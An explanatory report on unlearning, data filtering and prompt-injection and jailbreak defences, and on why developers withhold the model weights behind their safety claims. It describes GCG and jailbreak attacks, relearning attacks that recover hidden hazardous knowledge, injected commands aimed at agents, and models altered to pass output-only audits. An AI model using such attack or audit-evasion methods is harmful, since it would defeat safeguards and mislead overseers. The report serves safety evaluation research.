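# Why developers withhold the model weights behind their unlearning and robustness claims

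## Weights, checkpoints and the claims they back

A large language model runs on billions of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, inspect its internals and train it further. The companies and research groups that build these models publish safety claims, for instance that a model has lost the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, or that it still refuses harmful requests under attack. They often withhold the weights they tested, which leaves outsiders few ways to check the claims.

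In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) further trained Zephyr-7B, a freely downloadable model with seven billion weights, to remove its hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. The model's accuracy on their four-option biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. These scores don't establish whether the knowledge is gone or is still in the weights but harder to reach.

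### Removing, hiding and never learning

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training or after one treatment. Zephyr-7B before the treatment and Zephyr-7B after it are separate checkpoints, and the 29.3% was measured only on the treated one. A safety checkpoint is one on which somebody has measured a published unlearning or robustness claim.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has a chosen body of knowledge or capability. Li and colleagues used a method they named CUT, which trains the model to minimise a sum:

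L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is small when the model's internal activations on hazardous text are close to a shifted target. The shift is the difference between the activations for a prompt like "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and those for the same prompt with "expert" in place of "novice". L_retain is small when activations on harmless text stay close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. No term in the sum measures whether the facts are still in the weights.

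This is also true of unlearning methods other than CUT. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a fact in a model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database. They distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Researchers' "gold standard" for removing training data is to train a new model without it, which is often too expensive for today's largest models. Even then, the new model may infer from other material what the deleted text would have taught it.

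Some methods called unlearning do not change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes methods that update weights from methods that intervene while the model runs, for example by corrupting the input or editing activations. With a run-time method, the weights still contain the knowledge the method was meant to suppress, so a developer who released them would release that knowledge too.

Data filtering acts earlier. The developer removes text on a chosen topic before training, and the model never learns it.

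A robustness claim is a claim that a model or its safeguard keeps working when someone tries to defeat it. To support such a claim, Li and colleagues ran GCG on treated and untreated versions of a larger model, Yi-34B. GCG is an automated attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters that breaks a refusal. It broke the untreated model within 50 steps, while the treated model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. However, the test covered only one biology prompt and one security prompt, and GCG is a general-purpose attack. An adaptive attack, which a tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence, is usually harder to survive.

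### What a score near 25% means

The biology scores come from a test called WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing questions on how to build a weapon would help people build one, so Li and colleagues had experts write questions on material that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, borders on it or forms a component of it. They reported 4,157 questions (1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry), which cost over $200,000 to develop. The version in current use is somewhat smaller, with about 1,270 biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for the dangerous knowledge, the team also tested its models on 122 biology questions that it had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models did about as well on those as on the public set, before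 and after treatment.

WMDP measures a model's recall of facts, not its ability to carry out an attack. Li and colleagues took a low score to suggest that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would want, but thought a high-scoring model might still be unable to put the steps together. They also warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

A score of 29.3% is slightly better than guessing, since a blind guesser would score between about 23% and 27% on 1,520 questions nineteen times out of twenty. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and they cut the set to 868 by dropping questions that three language models could answer from the options alone. A model that knows no virology but has decent exam technique could therefore score well above 25% on the full set.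 One that falls almost to 25% has plausibly lost some of its ability to handle the questions themselves, either as well as the facts or instead of them. As a side effect, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, which supports this reading.

### From the paper to the weights

What an outsider can find out depends on what the developer hands over.

A reader who has only the paper can check its reasoning and look for tests that the developer left out. Li and colleagues, for example, reported in an appendix that further training on cybersecurity text brought a treated model's scores on the security questions back up, which gives a careful reader grounds to doubt that the treatment erased much. But the reader depends on what the developer chose to write down. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk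 Management*, observe that model cards, the fact sheets that accompany a release, often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing the filtering took. These omissions make conflicting results on filtering hard to compare.

Code lets outside researchers test the method on another model. If the method fails there, the developer can say that the settings or the model differed, and without the original weights, nobody outside can determine whether that explains the failure.

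An API lets customers send text to a model and receive its replies. It gives testers black-box access to the developer's own model, meaning they can examine it only from outside. They can rerun WMDP, reword the questions and try jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a refusal. A clean result proves little, as Deeb and Roger (2024) explain in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Nobody can try every jailbreak, and RMU, the version of the Li team's method that later papers test, withstood many automated attacks before hand-written ones succeeded.

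Some APIs offer more, such as the probabilities behind each word or the option to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the customer's own data. Testers call this grey-box access. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients, and lets testers retrain the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers of frontier models, those among the most capable today, often get only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

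### Checks that need more than queries

A relearning test trains the treated model briefly and looks at whether the lost knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it afresh. The trouble lies in the word "afresh". If the knowledge comes back after 200 steps, say, is that fast? Deeb and Roger saw that testers had no reliable yardstick, so they changed the design. They took facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and unlearned all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and examined it on the remaining fifth. Learning the year of one event does not teach the year of another, so any recovery on the held-out facts means that they were still in the weights. Their standard for full removal is strict:

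I(U(θ); Y) = 0

θ denotes the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the correct answer. After unlearning, the weights must contain no information about Y.

After retraining, accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88% of its original level for every method tested, including RMU, provided that unlearning had left the model's general performance intact. Unlearning therefore probably hid the knowledge in Zephyr-7B too, rather than removing it, although the main experiments used a different model, Llama 3 8B. The result applies to knowledge from a model's original training. Unlearning may look more successful on facts that researchers have added by later fine-tuning, so tests built on such facts can overstate how well a method works. To run this kind of check, a tester needs either the weights or an API that accepts arbitrary training data and allows queries to the retrained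 model.

Inspecting a model's internals is another way to look for residual knowledge, which is knowledge that stays in the weights after unlearning and could be recovered. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) surveys studies that found such knowledge where outputs showed none. In some, small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states detected it; in another, supposedly erased facts could still be decoded from intermediate layers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack.

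An inspection that finds no trace of the knowledge is much weaker evidence than one that finds it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on every layer of models treated with CUT, got barely better than chance accuracy, and concluded that CUT did more than mask the knowledge. Similar classifiers also do poorly on RMU models, yet jailbreaks and retraining both recover the knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) therefore recommends internal audits to complement behavioural tests and warns against treating the audits as proof of deletion.

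A tester can also compare the treated model with another checkpoint. A matched baseline, trained the same way but without the safety treatment, shows how much the treatment changed. It doesn't show what the model would be like if it had never learned the hazardous material. That requires a retrained reference, a model that went through the same training without the hazardous text. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for judging unlearning against a retrained reference rather than by outputs alone.

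Retrained references rarely exist for large models, so Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built them for small models of at most 1.7 billion weights. They taught each model invented facts, applied various unlearning methods, and trained a reference on the same text without the facts to be forgotten. Many unlearned models looked adequate on the phrasings used in training, but on new paraphrases they still assigned the forgotten facts much higher probability than facts they had never learned. The average gap was 2.82 nats, or roughly a seventeenfold difference in probability. Yang and Yeung also devised a screen that works without the retrained reference. It rejected the model that still held the facts in all 45 test settings and accepted the reference in 44. The screen still needs a second checkpoint, because it uses the model from before it learned the facts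 as its baseline.

### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case that auditors need more than queries. The space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so an auditor can show that a failure exists but never that none does. An API also hides the separate parts of a system, so a tester who meets a refusal cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With gradients, auditors can search for attacks far more efficiently, and with fine-tuning they can bring out dormant abilities. They can do both without a copy of the weights, through what the paper calls "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors run their own computations on a model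 that stays on the developer's servers.

Yang and Yeung took models that still held the facts and lowered the score of each forbidden answer by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 settings, the altered models passed every test that relied on running the model and scoring its answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reasonably defends querying. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says that such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Whether queries are enough seems to depend on the claim. If a company says that its service will not explain how to culture a pathogen, queries test what users encounter. If it says that the knowledge is no longer in the model, queries can refute the claim but not confirm it.

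### Method, treated checkpoint, baseline

Discussions of openness often fail to distinguish between publishing the method, the treated checkpoint and the matched baseline. The method lets others try the treatment on their own models. The treated checkpoint lets them test the claim on the model the developer measured. The matched baseline lets them see how much of the result the model would have shown without the treatment.

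Li's team released its code and models, and others had already released its baseline, Zephyr-7B. O'Brien's team published an unfiltered model beside its filtered ones. A company that treats its own unreleased model and publishes only the method has supplied neither the baseline nor the treated checkpoint, even if its paper looks open. The two checkpoints also carry different hazards, since the baseline contains all the dangerous knowledge and the treated checkpoint contains only what the treatment failed to remove.

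### Stated and inferred reasons

A developer that withholds an artifact (code, data, weights or other material needed to check a result) does not always give a reason. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they had filtered out of their training data, citing "an abundance of caution". Readers can test a stated reason against the developer's other conduct. For example, hazard would be a weak reason to withhold an unlearned copy of Zephyr-7B when anyone can download the untreated original.

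An inferred reason is an outsider's interpretation of what a developer does. O'Brien and colleagues also note that several frontier developers mention filtering their training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it judged success. Commercial secrecy would explain the missing details, but so would disappointing results, and the omission alone is not enough to tell which is the reason.

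Developers withhold weights for four kinds of reasons, stated or inferred. A developer may worry that the treated model still holds hazardous knowledge that someone who downloads it could recover. It may regard the underlying model and its training data as trade secrets. It may find that training a separate, publishable model takes too much computing power. Or it may expect outsiders to break its defence publicly.

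Three proposals would change the practice of withholding weights. Conferences could require authors to release code and models as a condition of publication. Legislators could give regulators and auditors a right of access to weights. Developers could let regulators, auditors or outside researchers check their claims by testing the weights in confidence.

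## Which safety checkpoints have been released and which have not

Across twelve prominent cases from 2024 to 2026, groups that applied unlearning or robustness methods to a freely downloadable model generally published the resulting weights. Anthropic and Google published no weights for the defences around their commercial models. More surprisingly, three papers co-written by Anthropic researchers also came without weights, although the models were small and the training text was public.

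### Treated versions of public models

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, contributed to three of the releases. In one, Li and colleagues released models treated with their unlearning method, RMU, for anyone to download. They withheld their 122 most sensitive questions. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers must also register to obtain the 24,453 biology papers that defined what the model should forget, and Li's team did not disclose which paper each test question came from. Outsiders can therefore attack the RMU models freely but can't fully trace how the test relates to the training data.

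In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make models stop when they start to produce something harmful. They trained small add-on matrices to preserve the model's activations on harmless text and push its activations on harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original. Their treated versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are public. A third model, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with other controls. Gray Swan, the security startup behind much of the work, offered access to Cygnet but did not publish its weights.

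The third release consisted of copies of Llama 3 8B treated with TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). TAR simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives that attack. The team claimed that its safeguards held through hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning. Keeping the weights private would have made little sense, because the claim is about what happens once strangers have them.

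Mistral, Meta and others had already published the untreated models, so none of these groups had to supply a matched baseline. The availability of the untreated models also limits the extra hazard of releasing the treated ones.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) is a test bed that combines 13 unlearning methods and 16 measures of success, with more than 450 published checkpoints. Many come from a benchmark called TOFU, in which researchers teach a model facts about invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. The collection includes retrained reference models that never saw the facts to be forgotten, so researchers can check whether a measure of unlearning distinguishes models that hold the facts from models that don't. Because the authors are invented, the TOFU checkpoints are harmless to release, but they are less informative about unlearning knowledge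 from a model's original training.

O'Brien's team, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, had to train its own baseline because its claim concerned filtering data before training. The team released 18 models with 6.9 billion weights each, including the unfiltered baseline, models trained with several strengths of filter, and versions with circuit breakers added. Most come with intermediate checkpoints, and the team also published its code and training mixes.

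O'Brien and colleagues thought the release was safe because their models are weaker than other open models of the same size and because they worked only with proxy material. In a blog post, they then invited others to attack the models and look for cases where filtering resists tampering less well than their experiments suggested. Withholding only the removed text seems sensible, since anyone trying to restore the knowledge could use it as a ready-made training set.

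### Meta's case for releasing a defended model

Meta has released a model with a different kind of defence, against prompt injections. A prompt injection is a command hidden in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an instruction on a web page to send the user's password to a stranger. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, trained models to ignore such commands. They built on an earlier open recipe called SecAlign.

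The training examples are simple. A trusted instruction asks for a recipe, given the name of a dish, and the untrusted data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" A good response gives the omelette recipe, and a bad one discusses yoga. Training then minimises this quantity over many such examples:

L = −log σ(β · log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

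x is the input with the injected command, y_w is the good response, and y_l is the bad one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it. The sigmoid function σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model prefers the good response by a wider margin than the original model did.

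Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign made larger models less useful as agents, although its developers had reported almost no loss of usefulness. SecAlign always put the injected command at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In one test, the last instruction was the user's request to read a file and adjust a rent payment, and a model trained this way returned nothing. Placing about half of the injections at the start instead raised the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, from 15.5% to 84.5%. The team also replaced old training answers, written by another model, with answers from the model it was about to train.

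On AgentDojo, injected commands succeeded 1.9% of the time against the defended version of Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 14.7% against the undefended model. On InjecAgent, another agent test, the defense reduced the rate from 53.8% to 0.5%. The defended model's 0% rate on web navigation is less impressive, because only 2.4% of those attacks succeeded against the undefended model.

Chen and colleagues published their code and the weights of two defended models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They gave two reasons for the release. First, companies can run the models where security matters, because the licences permit commercial use and the defence needs no extra computation. Second, open weights should speed up research on both attacks and defences. They argued the second point more forcefully in the first version of the paper, from July 2025, where they wrote that companies were already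 building such defences into closed models and that security researchers needed an open one to develop attacks and defences together. They present the models as a first step and do not claim to have solved prompt injection.

Because the weights are public, an attacker can use gradients on a private copy to find an injection that works, then use it against any company that runs the model. Meta accepted that risk. But openness is unusually easy to justify for prompt injection, because the defence protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it, and does not depend on keeping dangerous knowledge hidden in the weights. A developer could accept Meta's argument here and still reasonably refuse to release an unlearned model.

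Even this release is incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested the method on five models but name only the two defended Llama 3 models as released. They don't say why they left out the other three, which are two Alibaba models and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The code and all five undefended models are public, so an outsider could at least try to rebuild the missing defended versions.

### The missing half of gpt-oss

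In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of models with roughly 20 and 120 billion weights, under a licence that allows almost any use. The company said it had filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the training data. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that the resulting model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

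OpenAI released the models it had made safer but not the versions it had made dangerous, and few people would want it to. It also published no unfiltered baseline and gave no reason. The missing baseline matters more for checking the filtering claim. Anyone can attack gpt-oss, and OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new flaws in the smaller model. But if an attack elicits little biology knowledge, an outsider cannot tell whether that is because of the filter or whether the model would have known little anyway. OpenAI also did not describe its filter in any detail, as O'Brien and colleagues complained in their blog post.

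### Code without weights

Three papers with ties to Anthropic propose ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during its initial training, or to confine it where the developer can remove it. All three link to code, but none announces a release of trained weights or gives a reason for withholding them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a training method that reserves a small part of a network for an unwanted topic, lets text labelled as that topic update only that part, and sets the part to zero when training ends. The researchers used it to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. The code repository, safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*, lists scripts for the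 masked model, two filtered models and an unfiltered one, so a reader with enough computing power can make both the treated checkpoint and its baseline.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data, whereas earlier work had removed whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on a public collection of educational web pages.

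The third paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to a practical proposal. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to a network and trains each one mainly on a single subject. The developer can then delete a module to remove that subject. The paper's modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A hospital laboratory might get the virology module while the public does not. The largest model has 5 billion weights. AE Studio, a software company, did the work in collaboration with Anthropic, which supplied computing power for the largest experiments. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

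Outsiders cannot download a GRAM model with its dangerous modules removed and try to restore its knowledge of virology. This is odd, because GRAM's developers suggest that a company could delete those modules and publish the rest of the model. In July 2026 AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pointed to GRAM as a promising way to make open models safer. The full model would contain the material GRAM is meant to control, which is a reason to withhold it, but the method is supposed to make the stripped version safe to share.

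All three papers claim that removal survives fine-tuning by an adversary, and Rathi and Radford explicitly consider an attacker who has the weights. Without the released weights, a reader who wants to test the claim must first train a new model, which will differ somewhat from the one in the paper, and then attack it. This is inconvenient but feasible for models this small. The usual reasons for withholding weights look weak here, because the training text was public, the subjects were mostly harmless, and the computing had already been paid for. Perhaps nobody thought the checkpoints were worth uploading.

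### What Anthropic and Google offered in place of weights

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what content to allow and block. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer a wide range of questions it should refuse, such as how to make chemical weapons. Anthropic published neither the classifiers nor the model behind them, and gave no reason.

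Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on the challenge, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. However, the version they attacked refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use. Anthropic then built a more permissive version, which the bounty participants had not attacked, and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

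For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a newer version of its Constitutional Classifiers system online, in a challenge with eight levels. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 and published the result.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which added detectors that read Claude's internal activations and reported 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers. They too published no weights. Outsiders would now need access to Claude itself to study the detectors properly, since a detector that reads one model's activations is of little use without that model.

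Google DeepMind worked on the same problem as Meta but published much less of its work. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set up an agent that could read and send email, and planted commands telling it to pass on private details about its user. Automated attackers repeatedly rewrote the commands, keeping whatever worked best. The team used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore such commands, and reported how often each kind of attack succeeded before and after training, when some still got through. The team also found that several defences that looked good against fixed attacks did much worse once the attacker adapted to them.

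This evidence is useful and candid, but Google chose the scenario, ran the attacks and counted the results. It released no weights and gave no reason. Outsiders can attack Gemini through its public services, and since October 2025 a Google bounty programme has paid up to $30,000 for reports of serious flaws in its AI products, including attacks that make them take harmful actions on a user's account. But outsiders lack a matched baseline for measuring the effect of the training, which they do have for Meta's model.

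The lack of weights probably weakens the claim about Constitutional Classifiers less than it weakens the claims about small models, because Anthropic's claim was about a service with safeguards rather than about what information Claude lacks.

### Twelve cases side by side

| Claim | Who made it | Paper, code and data | Treated weights | Matched baseline | Reason stated for holding anything back |
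|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering keeps out biothreat knowledge and resists tampering (Deep Ignorance) | O'Brien and colleagues; EleutherAI, UK AI Security Institute | Paper, code, training mixes; removed text withheld | Yes, 6.9 billion | Yes | Caution over the removed text |
| Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge (RMU) | Li and colleagues; Center for AI Safety and others | Paper, code, most questions; biology papers on registration | Yes | Already public | 122 questions too sensitive |
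| Circuit breakers stop harmful output | Zou and colleagues; Gray Swan, Center for AI Safety and others | Paper, code | Yes for 7 and 8 billion; no for Cygnet | Already public | None stated for Cygnet |
| Safeguards survive fine-tuning (TAR) | Tamirisa and colleagues; Center for AI Safety and others | Paper, code | Yes, 8 billion | Already public | No major item held back |
| Test bed for unlearning methods (OpenUnlearning) | Dorna and colleagues; university researchers | Paper, code, data | Yes, over 450 checkpoints | Yes, with retrained references | No major item held back |
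| Model ignores injected commands (Meta-SecAlign) | Chen and colleagues; Meta, Berkeley | Paper, code | Yes for 8 and 70 billion; three other models not named as released | Already public | None stated |
| Filtered open model stays below high risk even after hostile fine-tuning (gpt-oss) | Wallace and colleagues; OpenAI | Paper; filtering details withheld | Yes, about 20 and 120 billion; hostile versions withheld | No unfiltered version | None stated for the baseline |
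| Masking confines a topic so that it can be cut out | Shilov and colleagues; Anthropic and others | Paper, code; public data | No, up to 254 million | No, but scripts to train one | None stated |
| Token filtering removes a capability | Rathi and Radford; Anthropic, Stanford | Paper, code; public data | No, up to 1.8 billion | No | None stated |
| Deleting modules removes a capability (GRAM) | Roland and colleagues; AE Studio, Anthropic | Paper, code; public data | No, up to 5 billion | No | None stated |
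| Classifiers block universal jailbreaks | Sharma and colleagues; Anthropic | Paper | No | No | None stated |
| Training makes Gemini resist injected commands | Shi and colleagues; Google DeepMind | Paper | No | No | None stated |

### Base model, developer and size

Size explains almost nothing here. The smallest models in the table are among those withheld, while OpenAI released one with about 120 billion weights.

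The type of base model is a better predictor of whether weights were released. All five projects that started from public models released at least some treated checkpoints. Neither of the two defences built around a closed commercial model came with weights, and for Gemini an obvious reason is that the treated checkpoint is the product. Among developers who trained a new model for the purpose, some released weights and others did not. O'Brien's team released everything except the removed text, OpenAI released the treated models but not the untreated ones, and the three Anthropic-linked teams released code but no weights.

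The type of developer also matters, but whether a checkpoint is released may depend more on its commercial use. Meta and OpenAI, both companies, published defended models. Gray Swan released two research models but withheld the one it was offering as a product, even though all three were derived from public models.

Only two teams explained why they withheld something, and both had published their treated weights. The five projects that published no treated weights gave no reason. This doesn't mean their reasons were bad, since research papers seldom explain why something is missing, and a company that has never published its main model may not think it has to justify withholding these weights.

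Twelve hand-picked cases can't establish how common it is to release or withhold weights. The table probably overstates how common releases are, because well-known ones are easier to find, partly because other researchers download them and write about them. The cases also overlap. Three of the seven releases involve the Center for AI Safety, and four of the five projects without weights involve Anthropic, with some of the same people on more than one paper. A policy change at one organisation could therefore change much of the table. If a paper doesn't mention weights, its authors might still share them on request.

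Meta's release shows that a large company can publish a defended model along with the means to test it. The small models from the Anthropic-linked papers show that weights can go unpublished even when neither size nor secret data prevents their release.

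## Withholding because the model may still hold hazardous knowledge

Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain a released model to bypass its refusals or to do harm directly, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. A company that finds a flaw in a model behind an API can patch the model, block the user or shut the service down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible because the developer gives up all such controls.

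Dario Amodei made the same point in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor their use or apply guardrails to them, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic had not signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

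Amodei was especially worried about biology. He thought a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, whereas a defence would take years even if everything went well. He therefore rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the tests should settle whether open models are riskier.

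Amodei was writing about whole frontier models, and he did not give this as Anthropic's reason for withholding any particular checkpoint. His argument is hard to apply to a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, but the case for withholding a large model is much stronger. The treatment may only have hidden the dangerous knowledge, so someone with the weights could recover it with some effort. Even a perfect treatment covers only its own subject, and a model that has lost its knowledge of virology may still be very good at hacking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers can use an open model to look for flaws in similar closed ones without the closed model's provider seeing them. A treated copy of a commercial model would suit that purpose well. A developer who misjudges any of these risks cannot recall the weights after release.

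### Hidden or gone

This reason for withholding weights depends on whether unlearning removed the hazardous knowledge or only suppressed it. Deeb and Roger explain the difference with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose a developer trains a model and then makes it unlearn the founding date, once in our world and once in a world where the organization was founded in 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should look the same in both worlds, apart from the usual randomness of training. If it only suppresses the fact, the weights still differ according to the date, and an attacker may be able to recover the date from them.

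Their test, which retrains the model on some of the unlearned facts and examines it on others, gives a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

They tried it on three sets of facts that models pick up in ordinary training: the historical dates, MMLU questions grouped so that the subjects overlapped little, and WMDP questions, with some removed so that one answer would not give away another. Each time, they retrained on 628 facts and held out 157. Besides RMU, they tested a method that makes the model less likely to produce the forbidden text while training it on harmless text, and one that trains it on wrong answers. The figure of at least 88% comes from these tests.

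Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered the dates. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li's team had published and recovered most of its lost accuracy. So the model probably scored only 29.3% on the biology questions in Li's team's test mostly because its knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

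The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate was under 35%, close to chance on multiple-choice questions, but the third method, RMU, failed even here. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly, which makes the change easy to reverse, but they tested only one such dataset.

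A model that passes this test could still hold the knowledge. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. To see how likely this was, Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the concealed birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test worked even when the hiding was fairly selective. The test does not work for skills such as programming, because nobody can split a skill into independent facts. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety does not strictly require removal, because knowledge that nobody can reach does no harm. But testers keep overestimating how hard it is to reach.

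Hidden knowledge is only part of the trouble, because a model can also be quick to learn a forbidden subject that it never knew. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why suppression does little about this. For one small step of an attacker's training, they show that

ΔS ≤ η · L · ‖Π g‖ + O(η²)

ΔS is the gain in the forbidden capability, η is the size of the step, and L limits how sharply the capability can change. The last factor, ‖Π g‖, is the size of the attacker's gradient in the directions that affect the capability. Most unlearning methods lower the model's current score without changing this gradient, so a model can score close to zero and still be easy to retrain.

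To test this, the researchers took a model with two billion weights that had never seen certain facts about 20 invented authors. They suppressed the topic, then trained the model on those facts and measured how well it reproduced them. The score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another method, NPO. Their own method, which shrinks the gradients as well as suppressing the answers, held up better in their experiments.

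These results give a developer good reason not to publish an unlearned frontier model, and equally good reason not to claim that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

### Never learning it: Deep Ignorance

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data should avoid the problem, since the model would have no hazardous knowledge to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues published the most thorough public test of this idea at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

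Their filter had two stages. A language model extracted a list of telltale terms from the biology papers in the WMDP project. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training text, were kept without further checks. The rest could go on to a small classifier, which the team had trained on 198,184 examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and from general text. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

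The team's strong filter removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage, which used a richer mix of scientific and instructional text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed about 5%. Each model then trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as did the unfiltered baseline.

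O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability in the filtered models. These models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer to a biology question without seeing the others. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breakers suppressed biology knowledge slightly better than filtering did.

The difference was larger when the team attacked the weights by fine-tuning the models on hazard-related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with circuit breakers, and the team reports a more than tenfold advantage over earlier defences. The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except an attack on internal activations, which worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions.

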